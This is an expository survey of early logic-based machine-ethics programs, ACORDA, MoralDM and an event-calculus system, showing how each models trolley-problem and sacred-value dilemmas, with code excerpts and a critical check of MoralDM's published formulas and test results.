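In a 2007 article, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob criticised the comparison between moral judgment and language. They questioned whether moral judgment is a separate faculty, whether it has a hierarchical structure like that of grammar, and whether moral differences between cultures resemble the settings that Chomsky used to explain differences between languages. *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), a report on a French seminar, summarises their reasoning that moral intuitions are partly automatic and closed to introspection, but also interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on social background. Grammar seems not to depend on beliefs in this way. Someone who changes their mind about whether a war is just may judge a bombing differently, but will not start to hear different sentences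 as grammatical.

Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser replied in 2008, accusing the two critics in their title of throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub. Mikhail's own claim was cautious enough to withstand part of the criticism. It held that the moral faculty resembles the language faculty "in some respects", that its rules are only "possibly" specific to morality, and that the evidence supports the idea at least modestly. The more ambitious version, in which moral judgments follow Chomsky's model of universal principles with adjustable parameters, has not held up well. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, found little evidence for it, though they thought that ease of learning suggests the brain is somehow prepared for morality.

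Cushman and Young (2011), two of Mikhail's co-authors on the web study, proposed instead that many patterns in moral judgment come from the ordinary, non-moral processes by which people attribute causes and intentions. On this account, people could distinguish means from side effects without a special moral grammar, because they need the distinction to understand plans of every kind.

A programmer doesn't have to decide whether humans inherit or learn moral rules, since a machine could apply the battery rule either way. But if Cushman and Young are right, most of the programmer's work is describing causes and intentions, and the moral rule can be short. Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs are structured this way.

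### Six cases and their verdicts

Pereira, at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Saptawijaya, at the Universitas Indonesia, took six cases from Mikhail. The only one not yet described is Collapse Bridge, in which a switch brings a footbridge down onto the track. The bridge stops the trolley, and a man who was standing on it dies. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, give the majority verdicts as Mikhail reported them:

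| Case | What saves the five | Harm to the man | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | the trolley leaves their track | side effect | permissible |
| Man-in-front | a heavy object stops the trolley | side effect | permissible |
| Collapse Bridge | the falling bridge stops it | side effect | permissible |
| Footbridge | the man's body stops it | means | impermissible |
| Loop | the man's body stops it | means | impermissible |
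| Drop Man | the man's body stops it | means | impermissible |

The distinction between means and side effect matches the majority judgment in all six cases, but personal force does not. The agent throws a switch in both Drop Man and Collapse Bridge, yet the majority rejects Drop Man and accepts Collapse Bridge. Only Footbridge involves a push, so a program that forbade only pushes would wrongly permit Drop Man. The table gives only the majority judgment for each case, so it does not show that people object less to Drop Man than to Footbridge.

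The verdict on Loop is doubtful. In the web study, 56% of participants thought it permissible to turn the trolley (95% confidence interval 53% to 59%). Greene and his colleagues also said in 2001 that most people accept it. A program that refuses to act in Loop therefore matches Mikhail's summary but not the majority view in the web sample.

The wording of the stories could also have affected the verdicts. In the versions that Pereira and Saptawijaya reprint, Footbridge, Loop and Drop Man each introduce "a heavy object" and then reveal that it is a man. The three permissible cases never describe the victim this way. If participants read the same words, some may have reacted to a person being called an object as well as to the structure of the act. Researchers later used these six cases to compare rival rules, so the doubts affect more than one system.

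### How ACORDA looks ahead

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their programs in ACORDA, a logic-programming system that works out the consequences of possible decisions before choosing among them. Each possible decision is an abducible, a statement that the program may assume without proving it. ACORDA combines each assumption with the facts and rules of the case to compute an abductive stable model, a consistent set of everything that follows, much like an answer set in the earlier Footbridge program. An integrity constraint then removes the models that contain an intentional killing, and ACORDA chooses among the rest by preferring fewer deaths.

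Here are the main rules that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote for Switch, in simplified notation. The predicate `option` makes a decision available, and `do` holds when the program assumes that decision.

```
side_track.
on_side(john).
human(john).

option(watch).
ending(five_die) :- do(watch).

option(switch) :- side_track.
trolley_on_side :- do(switch).
kill(1) :- trolley_on_side, on_side(X), human(X).
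ending(five_saved, ni_kill(N)) :- kill(N), trolley_on_side.
```

If the program assumes `watch`, the trolley goes straight and the model ends with five deaths. If it assumes `switch`, the trolley turns onto the side track, where John is standing. John is human, so `kill(1)` follows. The model then ends with `five_saved, ni_kill(1)`, meaning the five survive and the agent kills one person unintentionally. Further rules make the two decisions mutually exclusive and require every model to reach an ending.

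The program for Footbridge keeps the rules for watching and replaces the rest:

```
beside_agent(john).
human(john).
heavy(john).

option(shove(X)) :- beside_agent(X).
on_track(X) :- do(shove(X)).
stops_trolley(X) :- heavy(X), on_track(X).
kill(1) :- on_track(X), human(X).
kill(0) :- on_track(X), object(X).
ending(five_saved, ni_kill(N)) :- stops_trolley(X), object(X), kill(N).
ending(five_saved, i_kill(N)) :- stops_trolley(X), human(X), kill(N).
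```

John is standing near the agent, so the program can assume `shove(john)`. This puts him on the track, and because he is heavy, he stops the trolley. He is also human, so `kill(1)` holds and the last rule applies. The model ends with `five_saved, i_kill(1)`, where `i_kill` marks an intentional killing.

The doctrine of double effect then needs only one integrity constraint and a preference. This is the constraint:

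```
:- ending(five_saved, i_kill(N)).
```

The program rejects the model in which the agent shoves John and leaves only the one in which he watches. In the Switch case, neither model contains an intentional killing, so the program keeps both and applies its preference, which compares the number of deaths. Watching leads to five deaths and throwing the switch leads to one, so the program discards watching and throws the switch. If the numbers were equal, it would choose inaction.

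The program applies the constraint before it counts deaths, so it would rule out shoving John however many people were on the track. The constraint is therefore a filter of the kind described earlier. It always leaves at least one option, because watching is always available and no rule classes watching as an intentional killing.

Its final output also differs slightly in kind from the participants' answers, which were about whether throwing the switch was permissible. The constraint settles this by leaving both models in place, but the preference then selects a single decision. Someone who thinks the passer-by may throw the switch, but need not, would agree with the constraint and reject the preference.

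Pereira and Saptawijaya tested the rules on variants with a rock. If both John and a heavy rock are on the footbridge, the program selects shoving the rock, which stops the trolley and kills nobody. In a further variant, either John or the rock is on the bridge, and the program generates models for both possibilities. The usual preference would wrongly eliminate watching when John is on the bridge, because it would compare that option with shoving a rock that is present only in the other possibility. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore wrote a special preference for this variant, which removes any model in which the agent watches five people die while standing beside a rock. The program then gives the right answers, but this depends on a programmer noticing the problem and writing a rule specific to the rock.

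### What the case descriptions already contain

The programs returned the expected decision in all six cases, and Pereira and Saptawijaya concluded that their results agreed with those of the experiments on people. The significance of this agreement depends on how much of each verdict they had already written into the description of the case.

In the Switch case, the programmers' only rule for what happens after somebody throws the switch uses `ni_kill`, which labels the death unintentional. No fact about John, the track or the agent could make the program classify his death as intentional, so the constraint against intentional killing never rules out throwing the switch.

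The other five programs use a shared pair of rules to derive whether a killing is intentional. It is intentional if a human stops or slows the trolley and unintentional if an inanimate object does. In Man-in-front, the object on the track is a rock, so the death of the man in front of the rock is labeled `ni_kill`. In Collapse Bridge, the falling bridge stops the trolley, so the label is also `ni_kill`. In Drop Man, the switch drops John and John stops the trolley, so the label is `i_kill`. The programmer supplies facts about what stops the trolley, and the moral label follows from them. The rules do not refer to pushing, contact or muscular force, and the constraint rejects Drop Man and Footbridge for the same reason.

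Even so, "a human stops the trolley" is a rough substitute for "the agent harms somebody as a means". The rule has no condition for consent, so a heavy volunteer who asked the agent to push him would still count as the victim of an intentional killing, although Mikhail's definition of battery would exclude this case. The rule also ignores what the agent wants. Somebody who turns the trolley in Switch because he hates the man on the side track gets the label `ni_kill`, and somebody who watches because he wants the five dead gets no label.

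Mikhail's model requires more at this stage, including steps for inferring purposes and recognising battery. But his theory describes a conversion that people carry out in their heads, whereas ACORDA starts with the conversion already done and written as rules. ACORDA's programmer also decides which effects each act has and treats them as certain, a limitation that Pereira later addressed in work on uncertain cases.

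### Loop and the doctrine of triple effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect as a revision of the doctrine of double effect. She distinguished doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. In her example, a host wants to have fun with her friends but will not hold a party if she has to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help her clean up. She holds the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

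Kamm applied this to Loop. The agent turns the trolley to remove the original threat to the five. Turning it creates a new problem, because the loop would bring the trolley back to them, but the man's body will stop it. The agent therefore turns the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him, which Kamm's principle permits. She still forbids the shove in Footbridge, where the agent acts in order to make the trolley hit the man. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka's remark that most moral philosophers think turning the trolley in Loop is permissible, so the revision brings the principle closer to their opinion.

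The 2007 version of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* covered only double effect. In the longer version, Pereira and Saptawijaya added a program in which the looping track may have a man on it already or may be empty. If it is empty, the agent can turn the trolley and then shove a man onto the loop. In the same simplified notation, these are the rules that matter:

```
ending(five_saved, already_there) :- trolley_on_loop, man_on_loop.

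option(shove) :- do(switch), loop_empty.
ending(five_saved, placed_there) :- trolley_on_loop, do(shove).

:- ending(five_saved, placed_there).
```

If a man is already standing on the loop, turning the trolley leads to the ending `already_there`. The constraint does not apply, so the program selects throwing the switch. If the loop is empty, turning the trolley saves nobody unless the agent also shoves a man onto it. That leads to `placed_there`, which counts as an intentional killing. The constraint rules out that model, so the program selects watching instead of intervening.

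Pereira and Saptawijaya connect this with a feature of ACORDA called inspection, which checks whether something is true in a model without allowing any further assumptions. When a man is already on the loop, the program finds the obstacle by inspection. When the loop is empty, the program has to assume an extra act, the shove, to put an obstacle there. They treat the need for this extra act as the sign that the agent acts in order to cause the harm.

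This test is clear, but it differs slightly from Kamm's distinction, which concerns the agent's reasons. The program records only whether the agent put the victim on the track, so an agent who turned the trolley in Loop in order to kill the man would pass the test but violate her principle. In practice, the test comes close to Waldmann and Dieterich's distinction between acting on the trolley and acting on the victim, which does not involve intentions.

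In Loop, the program refuses to turn the trolley under double effect, as Mikhail's table requires, and turns it under triple effect, as the majority in the web study would allow. Agreement with people's judgments on this case cannot support either principle until researchers establish what most people think about it.

### A counterfactual test for means

In later work, collected in their 2016 book on programming machine ethics, Pereira and Saptawijaya used a counterfactual test to identify means. They checked whether the agent would still have achieved the good result if the harm had not happened. If not, the harm was a means, and the doctrine of double effect forbids the act. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

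They adapted a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The program first finds the assumptions that explain what actually happened. It then makes the harm false by intervention, which means switching off the rules that would otherwise derive it. Finally, it works out what follows from the changed situation.

A stripped-down set of causal rules shows the effect on three cases:

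```
Switch:      hit <- throw_switch.   saved <- throw_switch.
Footbridge:  hit <- shove.          saved <- hit.
Loop:        hit <- throw_switch.   saved <- throw_switch, hit.
```

Suppose the agent in Switch throws the switch but the trolley doesn't hit the man. The rule for `saved` still applies, so the hit was a side effect. In Footbridge, removing the hit also removes the only thing that saves the five, so the hit was a means. The same is true in Loop, where turning the trolley doesn't save the five without the man's body. This closely resembles Thomson's test, except that the program removes the harm instead of the victim.

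The programmer no longer needs the labels `i_kill` and `ni_kill`, and one question covers every case, including Switch. The programmer still has to write `saved <- hit` for Footbridge and `saved <- throw_switch` for Switch, and the verdicts depend on that difference. But these rules describe what stops the trolley, so anybody can check them against the story without first deciding whether the act is wrong.

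The test can misclassify a harm when there is a backup cause. In Man-in-front, the trolley reaches the man before it reaches the heavy object. If he were large enough to stop the trolley by himself, his body would save the five. But the object would have saved them if the trolley had missed him, so the test would classify the hit as a side effect.

The programmer also has to choose which event to test. Suppose the program for Footbridge also contains the rule `dead <- hit`, and the programmer tests the death instead of the hit. The man's body would have stopped the trolley and saved the five even if he had survived the hit, so the program treats his death as a side effect. Five lives outweigh one, and the program permits the shove. To get the usual verdict, the programmer has to test the hit, which is the harm that Mikhail classed as battery.

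## 2008–2015: MoralDM and refusal as insensitivity to numbers

ACORDA refuses the push in Footbridge because a constraint removes that option before the program compares deaths. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), from Northwestern University, models refusals differently. Its program, MoralDM, always compares the numbers, but if a choice affects something people hold sacred, it can treat very unequal totals as about the same, and then it does nothing.

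### Sacred values and the food convoy

A sacred value, also called a protected value, is one that people refuse to trade against other goods. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed in 1997 that such values come from rules about actions rather than from the worth people attach to outcomes. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) predicted from this that people would object more strongly to acts that damage a value they hold sacred than to omissions that do the same damage. This preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts is called omission bias.

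In one of their scenarios, a convoy of food trucks is heading for a refugee camp during a famine. A second camp has more refugees. Sending the convoy there instead would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani (2009) reports that 63% of the participants refused to divert the convoy.

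People refuse to divert the convoy even though the order involves no personal force, since the person who gives it touches nobody. The 100 deaths are also a side effect, because the food would save the second camp even if the first had another supply. The doctrine of double effect would therefore permit the order, and so would a rule against pushing. The case resembles Switch, where most people accept the harm even though it saves fewer lives for each life lost. So the feature that psychologists were trying to isolate with Footbridge does not explain why people refuse to divert the convoy.

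Dehghani adopted quantity insensitivity as the explanation. If someone thinks that causing 100 deaths is about as wrong as causing 1,000, the difference between the numbers gives them little reason to act. Baron and Spranca rejected the simpler idea that a sacred value has infinite worth, because people who believed that would spend all their effort protecting it and neglect everything else. The evidence for insensitivity is modest in places, and two experiments in *Protected values and omission bias* showed only a weak tendency for people with protected values to care less about how many harmful acts were involved.

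### From a story to two options

MoralDM starts from a story that a researcher has rewritten in short sentences of simplified English. A language system called EA NLU translates these sentences into predicate calculus, a notation for stating the properties of things and the relations between them. When a phrase has several possible meanings, the researcher picks one from a list.

Dehghani and his colleagues wanted to reduce what they called tailorability, the risk that programmers describe a case in whatever way makes their model succeed. EA NLU served several projects and drew on about 1.2 million facts from ResearchCyc, a general store of everyday knowledge, so nobody had designed its vocabulary around moral dilemmas. This improves on ACORDA, whose programmers wrote each case by hand. But the rewriting still leaves room for choice. For example, the simplified convoy story states outright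 that the order "will cause 100 people to die".

From the sentences, EA NLU infers that the listener has two options, and it records what each one causes. In simplified notation, the result looks like this:

```
option(order).       causes(order, save_1000).
                     causes(order, die_100).
option(inaction).    causes(inaction, die_1000).
```

Both options cause deaths in this description. The program has no separate relation for allowing harm, so only the label `inaction` reflects the doctrine of doing and allowing.

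MoralDM then checks whether an option involves a sacred value. It looks up each consequence in a list of kinds of thing and kinds of event that count as sacred together:

```
sacred(A) :- causes(A, E), affects(E, X),
             isa(X, Kind), isa(E, Event),
             sacred_value(Kind, Event).

sacred_value(person, dying).
sacred_value(fish, extinction).
sacred_value(forest, deforestation).
```

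The list in Dehghani's dissertation has ten entries. Some are general, such as the death of a person. Others, such as laying off factory workers or letting an army operate in a nature reserve, seem to come from particular test stories. The researchers reduced tailorability when translating the stories, but this list brings some of it back.

### The three decision rules

MoralDM next adds up the good and bad effects of each option, counting each person saved as 1 and each death as −1. Ordering the convoy to the second camp saves 1,000 people and kills 100, for a total of 900. The researchers give inaction a total of −900.

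A separate module decides how far apart two totals are. It uses order-of-magnitude reasoning, a method that engineers developed for comparing quantities roughly, as a coarse balance compares weights. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, simplified an existing system to three relations and one parameter, *k*, between 0 and 1:

- *A* is **close to** *B* if |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × the larger of |*A*| and |*B*|.
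- *B* is **greater than** *A* if |*A*| ≤ *k* × |*B*|.
- *A* is **distant from** *B* if |*A* − *B*| > *k* × the larger of |*A*| and |*B*|.

The upright bars mean that a number's minus sign is ignored. Every pair of numbers is either "close" or "distant", never both. Raising *k* makes more pairs count as close, so the program becomes less sensitive to numbers. With *k* at 0.5, for instance, 60 is close to 100 because the difference of 40 is less than half of 100, while 40 is distant from 100.

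Three rules then make the decision:

```
choose(A) :- not sacred(A), highest_total(A).
choose(A) :- sacred(A), distant_totals, highest_total(A).
choose(A) :- sacred(A), close_totals, inaction(A).
```

The first rule applies when no sacred value is at stake, and it maximises the total. The second applies when a sacred value is at stake but the outcomes are very unequal, and it also maximises. Only the third lets the system refuse to bring about the greater good. The design is therefore meant to produce a threshold constraint.

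The prose descriptions of the third rule differ from the code. Dehghani and his colleagues write that it selects the option that does not violate a sacred value, but in the convoy case both options lead to deaths, so no such option exists. The rule in the dissertation's appendix requires the chosen option to be inaction and to involve a sacred value itself. MoralDM refuses to order the convoy because both options involve a sacred value, the totals count as close, and one option is to do nothing, not because ordering it would violate a sacred value.

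### Checking the convoy example

For the third rule to apply, 900 and −900 have to count as close. The program sets *k* from the two totals *a* and *b* and then adjusts it by an amount called ε:

- *k* = 1 − |*a* / *b*|
- ε = *k* / (1 − *k*) if *k* is below ½
- ε = (1 − *k*) / *k* if *k* is ½ or more

It uses *k* + ε if the decision involves a sacred value and *k* − ε if it does not.

In the convoy case, |900 / −900| is 1, so *k* is 0. The formula for small *k* then gives ε = 0 / 1 = 0. The 2008 paper nevertheless uses ε = 1, which increases *k* from 0 to 1, and concludes that the totals are close. The stated formulas give ε = 1 only when *k* is exactly ½.

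Correcting ε would not be enough. Even with *k* at 1, the printed definitions count two totals as close only if they differ by no more than the larger one. No pair with opposite signs can meet this condition, because a positive number and a negative one always differ by more than the size of either. The convoy totals, 900 and −900, differ by 1,800, so they are distant whatever value *k* takes. The second rule would apply, and MoralDM would divert the convoy, the opposite of the decision that the researchers report.

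*Order of Magnitude Reasoning* and the main text of the dissertation repeat the same figures. A likely explanation is in the dissertation's appendix, where the rules compare the good and bad effects of a single option rather than the totals for the two options. Ordering the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so *k* = 1 − 100 / 1,000 = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

| Numbers compared | *k* | ε | Sacred value | No sacred value |
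|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and −900, by the formulas | 0 | 0 | distant | distant |
| 900 and −900, with the ε in the papers | 0 | 1 | distant | distant |
| −100 and 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.11 | distant | distant |
| 100 and 1,000, ignoring the minus sign | 0.9 | 0.11 | close | distant |

Only the last row gives the results that the researchers describe. The difference there is 900, which is below the limit of about 1,011 with a sacred value, so the numbers are close, and above the limit of about 789 without one, so they are distant. The published convoy verdict follows if the program ignored the minus sign. The appendix doesn't show whether it did, because it lists only some of the program's rules and omits the one that makes this comparison.

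But with this repair, the sizes of the numbers do not affect the result. For any two positive numbers, with *a* the smaller and *b* the larger, *k* is 1 − *a* / *b*, so *k* times *b* equals their difference, *b* − *a*. The formula therefore places every pair exactly on the line between close and distant, and the adjustment alone decides which side it falls on. A sacred value always adds ε, so the numbers always come out close.

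Suppose diverting the convoy would save a million people instead of 1,000. Then *k* is 0.9999 and ε is a little over 0.0001. Their sum is just above 1, so the numbers count as close and MoralDM still refuses, as it would for a billion. The program was meant to become less sensitive to numbers, but on the only reading that gives the published verdict, the numbers make no difference. The constraint is absolute, as in ACORDA, and the rule for sacred values with distant totals never applies. The researchers could have avoided this by giving *k* a fixed value for sacred decisions and a lower one for others, so that the ratio between the outcomes would matter.

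### Direct harm and the place of intervention

MoralDM has no predicate for personal harm. Its nearest equivalents are two features of a case's causal structure, which only raise or lower *k* and don't forbid anything.

One is the place of intervention, which the researchers took from Waldmann and Dieterich's experiments with the restaurant bomb. The program checks whether the option acts on the threat or on a potential victim. The appendix defines the second possibility roughly as follows:

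```
acts_on_patient(A) :- causes(A, E), affects(E, Group),
                      members_are(Group, Kind),
                      acts_on(A, X), isa(X, Kind).
```

Throwing a guest onto the bomb and the push in Footbridge both satisfy this rule, since the agent acts on a person and the outcome affects people. But the rule compares kinds of thing, not individuals, and doesn't require the act to harm anybody, so pulling one of the five workers off the track would satisfy it too.

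The other feature is whether the option causes harm directly or indirectly. The code checks for harm that follows from a consequence of the choice instead of from the choice itself, a pattern it calls `doubleEffect`. Despite the name, the rule only counts causal steps and does not distinguish means from side effects. In Footbridge, for example, the trolley's impact comes one step after the shove but is still a means.

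The publications disagree about which way to adjust *k* for both features. The 2008 paper summarises the psychology as showing that people pay more attention to numbers when they act on the threat than when they act on a victim, which agrees with Waldmann and Dieterich's account of where people direct their attention. The companion paper, *MoralDM* by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, summarises the same finding the opposite way. It adds that people are less sensitive to numbers when they cause harm directly, so indirect harm should make them more sensitive.

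| Description | Acting on a victim makes the model | Indirect harm makes the model |
|---|---|---|
| The psychology | less sensitive to numbers | more sensitive |
| *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* | more sensitive | more sensitive |
| *MoralDM* | more sensitive | less sensitive |
| *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* | more sensitive | less sensitive |
| Dehghani, main text | less sensitive | less sensitive |
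| Dehghani, rules in the appendix | less sensitive | more sensitive |

The descriptions together cover all four possible combinations. Only the rules in the appendix agree with the psychology on both points. Those rules are probably the best guide to what the program did, since the other descriptions are prose summaries. A reader who rebuilt MoralDM from any one of the three papers would give at least one feature the wrong effect.

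The convoy verdict doesn't depend on this, because the researchers treat both options as indirect and as acting on the threat, so only the sacred value sets *k*. It should matter a great deal in the trolley cases, but the appendix uses the same ε for causal structure as for sacred values. In Switch, *k* is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and ε is 0.25. If the program classifies the harm as indirect, it subtracts 0.25, then adds 0.25 for the sacred value. That returns *k* to 0.8 and the limit to 4, which is exactly the difference between five and one, so the numbers still count as close. In Footbridge, acting on the victim adds another 0.25, and the numbers are close again. If the program ran these formulas, it refuses to act in both cases, although most people accept Switch. Under these formulas, the causal features can't separate impersonal from personal harm once a life is at stake.

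### Solved cases as precedents

MoralDM also reasons by analogy. While the program applies the three rules to a new case, a second module compares the case with ones already solved. This module uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, an older program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of how people draw analogies. The engine matches two descriptions mainly by their relations, such as what causes what, and less by surface details. It then fills gaps in the new case with matching parts of the old one.

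For the convoy case, the module can draw an analogy with a story about a government office that funds a factory with 50 workers. Moving the money to another factory would save 500 jobs there but put the 50 out of work. The engine matches moving the money with ordering the convoy, the 50 workers with the 100 refugees, and inaction in one case with inaction in the other. MoralDM chose inaction in the factory case, so the analogy supports inaction for the convoy.

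The module accepts an analogy only if the two cases are similar enough and their outcomes have the same order-of-magnitude relation. If several solved cases pass, it chooses the option with the most support. When the rules and the analogies give different answers, the 2008 version follows the rules. The version in the dissertation follows the analogies if the new case closely resembles a solved one.

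Dehghani set the similarity threshold at 0.45 after trying several values on four scenarios drawn at random from his test set. The convoy and factory stories have a similarity score of 0.474, just above the threshold. Choosing the threshold on some of the test cases makes the later test results look better than they would on new scenarios.

MoralDM can use analogy to refuse when none of its rules fits. In one of Ritov and Baron's scenarios about Israeli settlements, the rules fail because nothing in the program's list marks Israeli land as sacred. The analogy module still gives the expected answer because it finds a similar case about saving a nature reserve. The program doesn't represent why anyone would object to giving up the land, so its only justification for the verdict is the similarity between the two stories.

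### What the tests compared

All the tests used majority match, which counts the program as correct on a case if it gives the answer most participants gave. *MoralDM* covers the four scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich and the twelve from Ritov and Baron, while *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* also covers a set of eight scenarios from both studies.

| Cases | Rules alone | Analogy alone | Whole program |
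|---|---|---|---|
| Waldmann and Dieterich, 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ritov and Baron, 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Mixed set, 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

In the larger test of twelve cases, the rules failed on four because they did not cover something peculiar to the story. Analogy answered three of these correctly but failed on the fourth. EA NLU could not translate eight of the twelve cases, so the researchers encoded those by hand, which removed MoralDM's protection against tailored descriptions.

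A program with no moral knowledge that always answered "do nothing" would probably have matched the majority answer in all twelve stories, while MoralDM matched it in eleven. Dehghani reports that cost-benefit analysis mispredicts the participants' answer in every story. Acting has the higher total in the convoy and factory stories, and in a third where moving road-safety funds would save 200 lives but lose 50, so the majority answer in these three is to do nothing. If the other nine have the same form, inaction is the majority answer in all twelve.

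This remains an inference, because the publications don't list the majority answer for each scenario. *MoralDM* also says, as evidence against it, that the two options in Ritov and Baron's scenarios have equal utilities. But that is plainly untrue of the convoy scenario, and if it were true in general, cost-benefit analysis would make no prediction that could turn out wrong.

The researchers reported that the scores were statistically significant, with *p* below 0.005 for eight out of eight and below 0.01 for eleven out of twelve. These figures are consistent with a comparison against coin tossing, which would get eight out of eight right about once in 256 attempts. Coin tossing is the wrong baseline when almost every correct answer may be the same. To show that MoralDM recognises when people refuse, researchers would need to test it on cases in which a sacred value is at stake and most people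 nevertheless act.

The high score for analogy alone has the same weakness. For each of the twelve cases, the module could use the other eleven and their solutions. If those solutions were all "inaction", that was the only answer it could copy.

The four scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich seem to test personal harm better, but the program's success on them is weak evidence that it distinguishes the two kinds of harm, because it is unclear which options it received. According to *MoralDM*, each scenario offers a choice between two acts with equal outcomes, such as throwing the restaurant bomb or throwing a guest onto it, and doing nothing is not an option. The program chose the act that people preferred in all four. The published rules can't explain these choices, because the deontological rule returns only inaction and the utilitarian rules have no basis for choosing between equal totals.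 *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* also reports that people always chose the lower total in the mixed set, which includes cases from the same study. If so, the options in those cases were not just two acts with equal outcomes.

Another experiment measured how the number of solved cases available to the analogy module affected its answers. The researchers built all 254 possible libraries of one to seven solved cases from the eight cases of the mixed set, and had the module judge the cases missing from each library. With larger libraries, the module gave more correct answers and failed to answer less often. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

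### Sacred values without refusal

Dehghani tested the link between sacred values and inaction in Iran. He gave four of Ritov and Baron's scenarios to 270 people who were studying at the University of Tehran or preparing for university. The table shows how many held the value sacred and what most of those people chose.

| Scenario | Held the value sacred | Majority choice among them |
|---|---|---|
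| Food convoy | 67% | divert it (79%) |
| Saving some fish species by losing others | 42% | act (81%) |
| Trading old-growth forest for a larger area | 29% | do nothing (89%) |
| Moving support between factories | 23% | do nothing (85%) |

In the forest and factory scenarios, participants who held a value sacred were more likely to refuse, as Ritov and Baron had found, but in the other two scenarios they were more likely to act. Many participants explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. Dehghani did not think these people were simply maximising, since they regarded life as sacred and saw the loss as a sacrifice.

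The review *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* confirmed that protected values correlate with omission bias. It argued that few people have protected values against omissions, because a duty never to omit something could create endless obligations. In *Protected Values*, by contrast, people who judged environmental scenarios tended to act when they had a protected value, and they more often described a duty to act than a ban on acting. A program that detects a sacred value therefore also needs to know what the value requires before it can predict a refusal.

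Dehghani responded by adding a rule for sacrifice:

```
choose(A) :- sacred(A), highest_total(A),
             affects_group(A, Group),
             moral_to_sacrifice(Group).
```

With this rule and the fact `moral_to_sacrifice(person)`, MoralDM matched the Iranian majority in all four scenarios. In effect, the new rule makes the program maximise the total whenever the culture approves of sacrifice. Dehghani thought that most participants had also weighed costs and benefits in the other three scenarios, where only a minority held the value sacred. If so, a program that always chose the higher total would also match the majority in all four, and these verdicts cannot show whether the sacrifice rule describes people's reasons better.

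### Stories and generalised cases

The success of analogy led Dehghani to ask whether people use their culture's stories in the same way. One story he studied is about Pourya Vali, a famous Iranian wrestler. Before a match, the wrestler overhears his young opponent's mother praying that her son will win the prize money and buy a house, so he loses on purpose.

Dehghani wrote new dilemmas that differed from the story in controlled ways. One replaced wrestling with table tennis but kept the moral structure. In another, which was still about wrestling, the mother prayed for expensive new clothes, which removes much of the reason for the sacrifice. Participants chose what the champion should do and named any story the dilemma brought to mind. Iranians and Americans answered differently, and Dehghani concluded that the decisive factor was whether people had access to a story with a similar structure.

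He then simulated the results with MoralDM by adding the Iranian stories to its library. The module now also had to check whether the intention behind the old choice was moral and whether the new choice shared it. Some of these checks were very specific, such as one that rejected an analogy if the choice would hurt a Muslim. The stories concern a different moral question from the trolley cases. Pourya Vali gives up something of his own, so an analogy with him may explain why somebody accepts a loss, but not why anyone refuses to impose one on somebody else.

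The original module compared each new case with every case in its memory, which would be too slow with a large library and is not how people remember. Dehghani and his colleagues planned to replace this search with MAC/FAC, a model of memory that first picks out a few cases with similar contents and then compares their structure with that of the new case.

Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus made this change in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015). They also let the program merge similar solved cases into generalisations, which keep what the cases have in common, and compared how well generalisations and single cases served as precedents. Their test scenarios were deliberately easy to confuse, so a precedent that looked right could lead to the wrong answer. This made them a fairer test of analogy than the twelve scenarios.

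Generalisation could in principle give a machine the distinction between personal and impersonal harm, which MoralDM's formulas do not include. If its library held many solved cases of both kinds, the machine might form one generalisation for acts that move a threat and another for acts that use a person's body to stop it, so the programmer would no longer have to define personal harm. But the generalisations can only contain relations that the case descriptions record. If those descriptions omit muscular force or the agent's plan, adding more solved cases will not supply the missing information.

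## 2015–2017: Tracing harm through events, beliefs and intentions

ACORDA and MoralDM both start from a description that states what each act leads to, and ACORDA's program for Switch also states that the killing is unintentional. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that such a program does no moral reasoning of its own, because the programmer supplies the moral character of the outcome. It also needs new rules for every case. ACORDA's Footbridge rule labels a killing intentional if a human stops the trolley and dies, but those conditions don't show intent, so another programmer could attach the opposite label to them.

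They proposed two separate layers. The lower one describes how trolleys, tracks and bodies behave and contains no ethics. The upper one contains general moral rules, which the program applies to whatever the lower layer predicts. A programmer can then change the story without changing the moral rules, and the program has to infer whether a death is a means to an end.

### Events and changing facts

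Their lower layer used the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 for reasoning about what happens over time. It represents events, such as a crash, and fluents, which are facts that can change, such as the trolley's position. An event makes some fluents true and others false. A fluent normally keeps its value until an event changes it, so the programmer doesn't have to state at every moment that the people on the track are still alive.

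Berreby and colleagues wrote a simplified event calculus as an answer set program, with time in whole steps. They distinguished actions, which the agent must choose, from automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold. In simplified notation, these are the central rules:

```
holds(F, T+1) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F).
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not ended(F, T), not momentary(F).
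occurs(E, T)  :- automatic(E), possible(E, T), not overtaken(E, T).
```

Under the first rule, an event's effects hold one step later. Under the second, a fluent persists unless something ends it or it is momentary, like the position of a moving trolley. Under the third, an automatic event happens when it is possible and no higher-priority event is possible at the same time.

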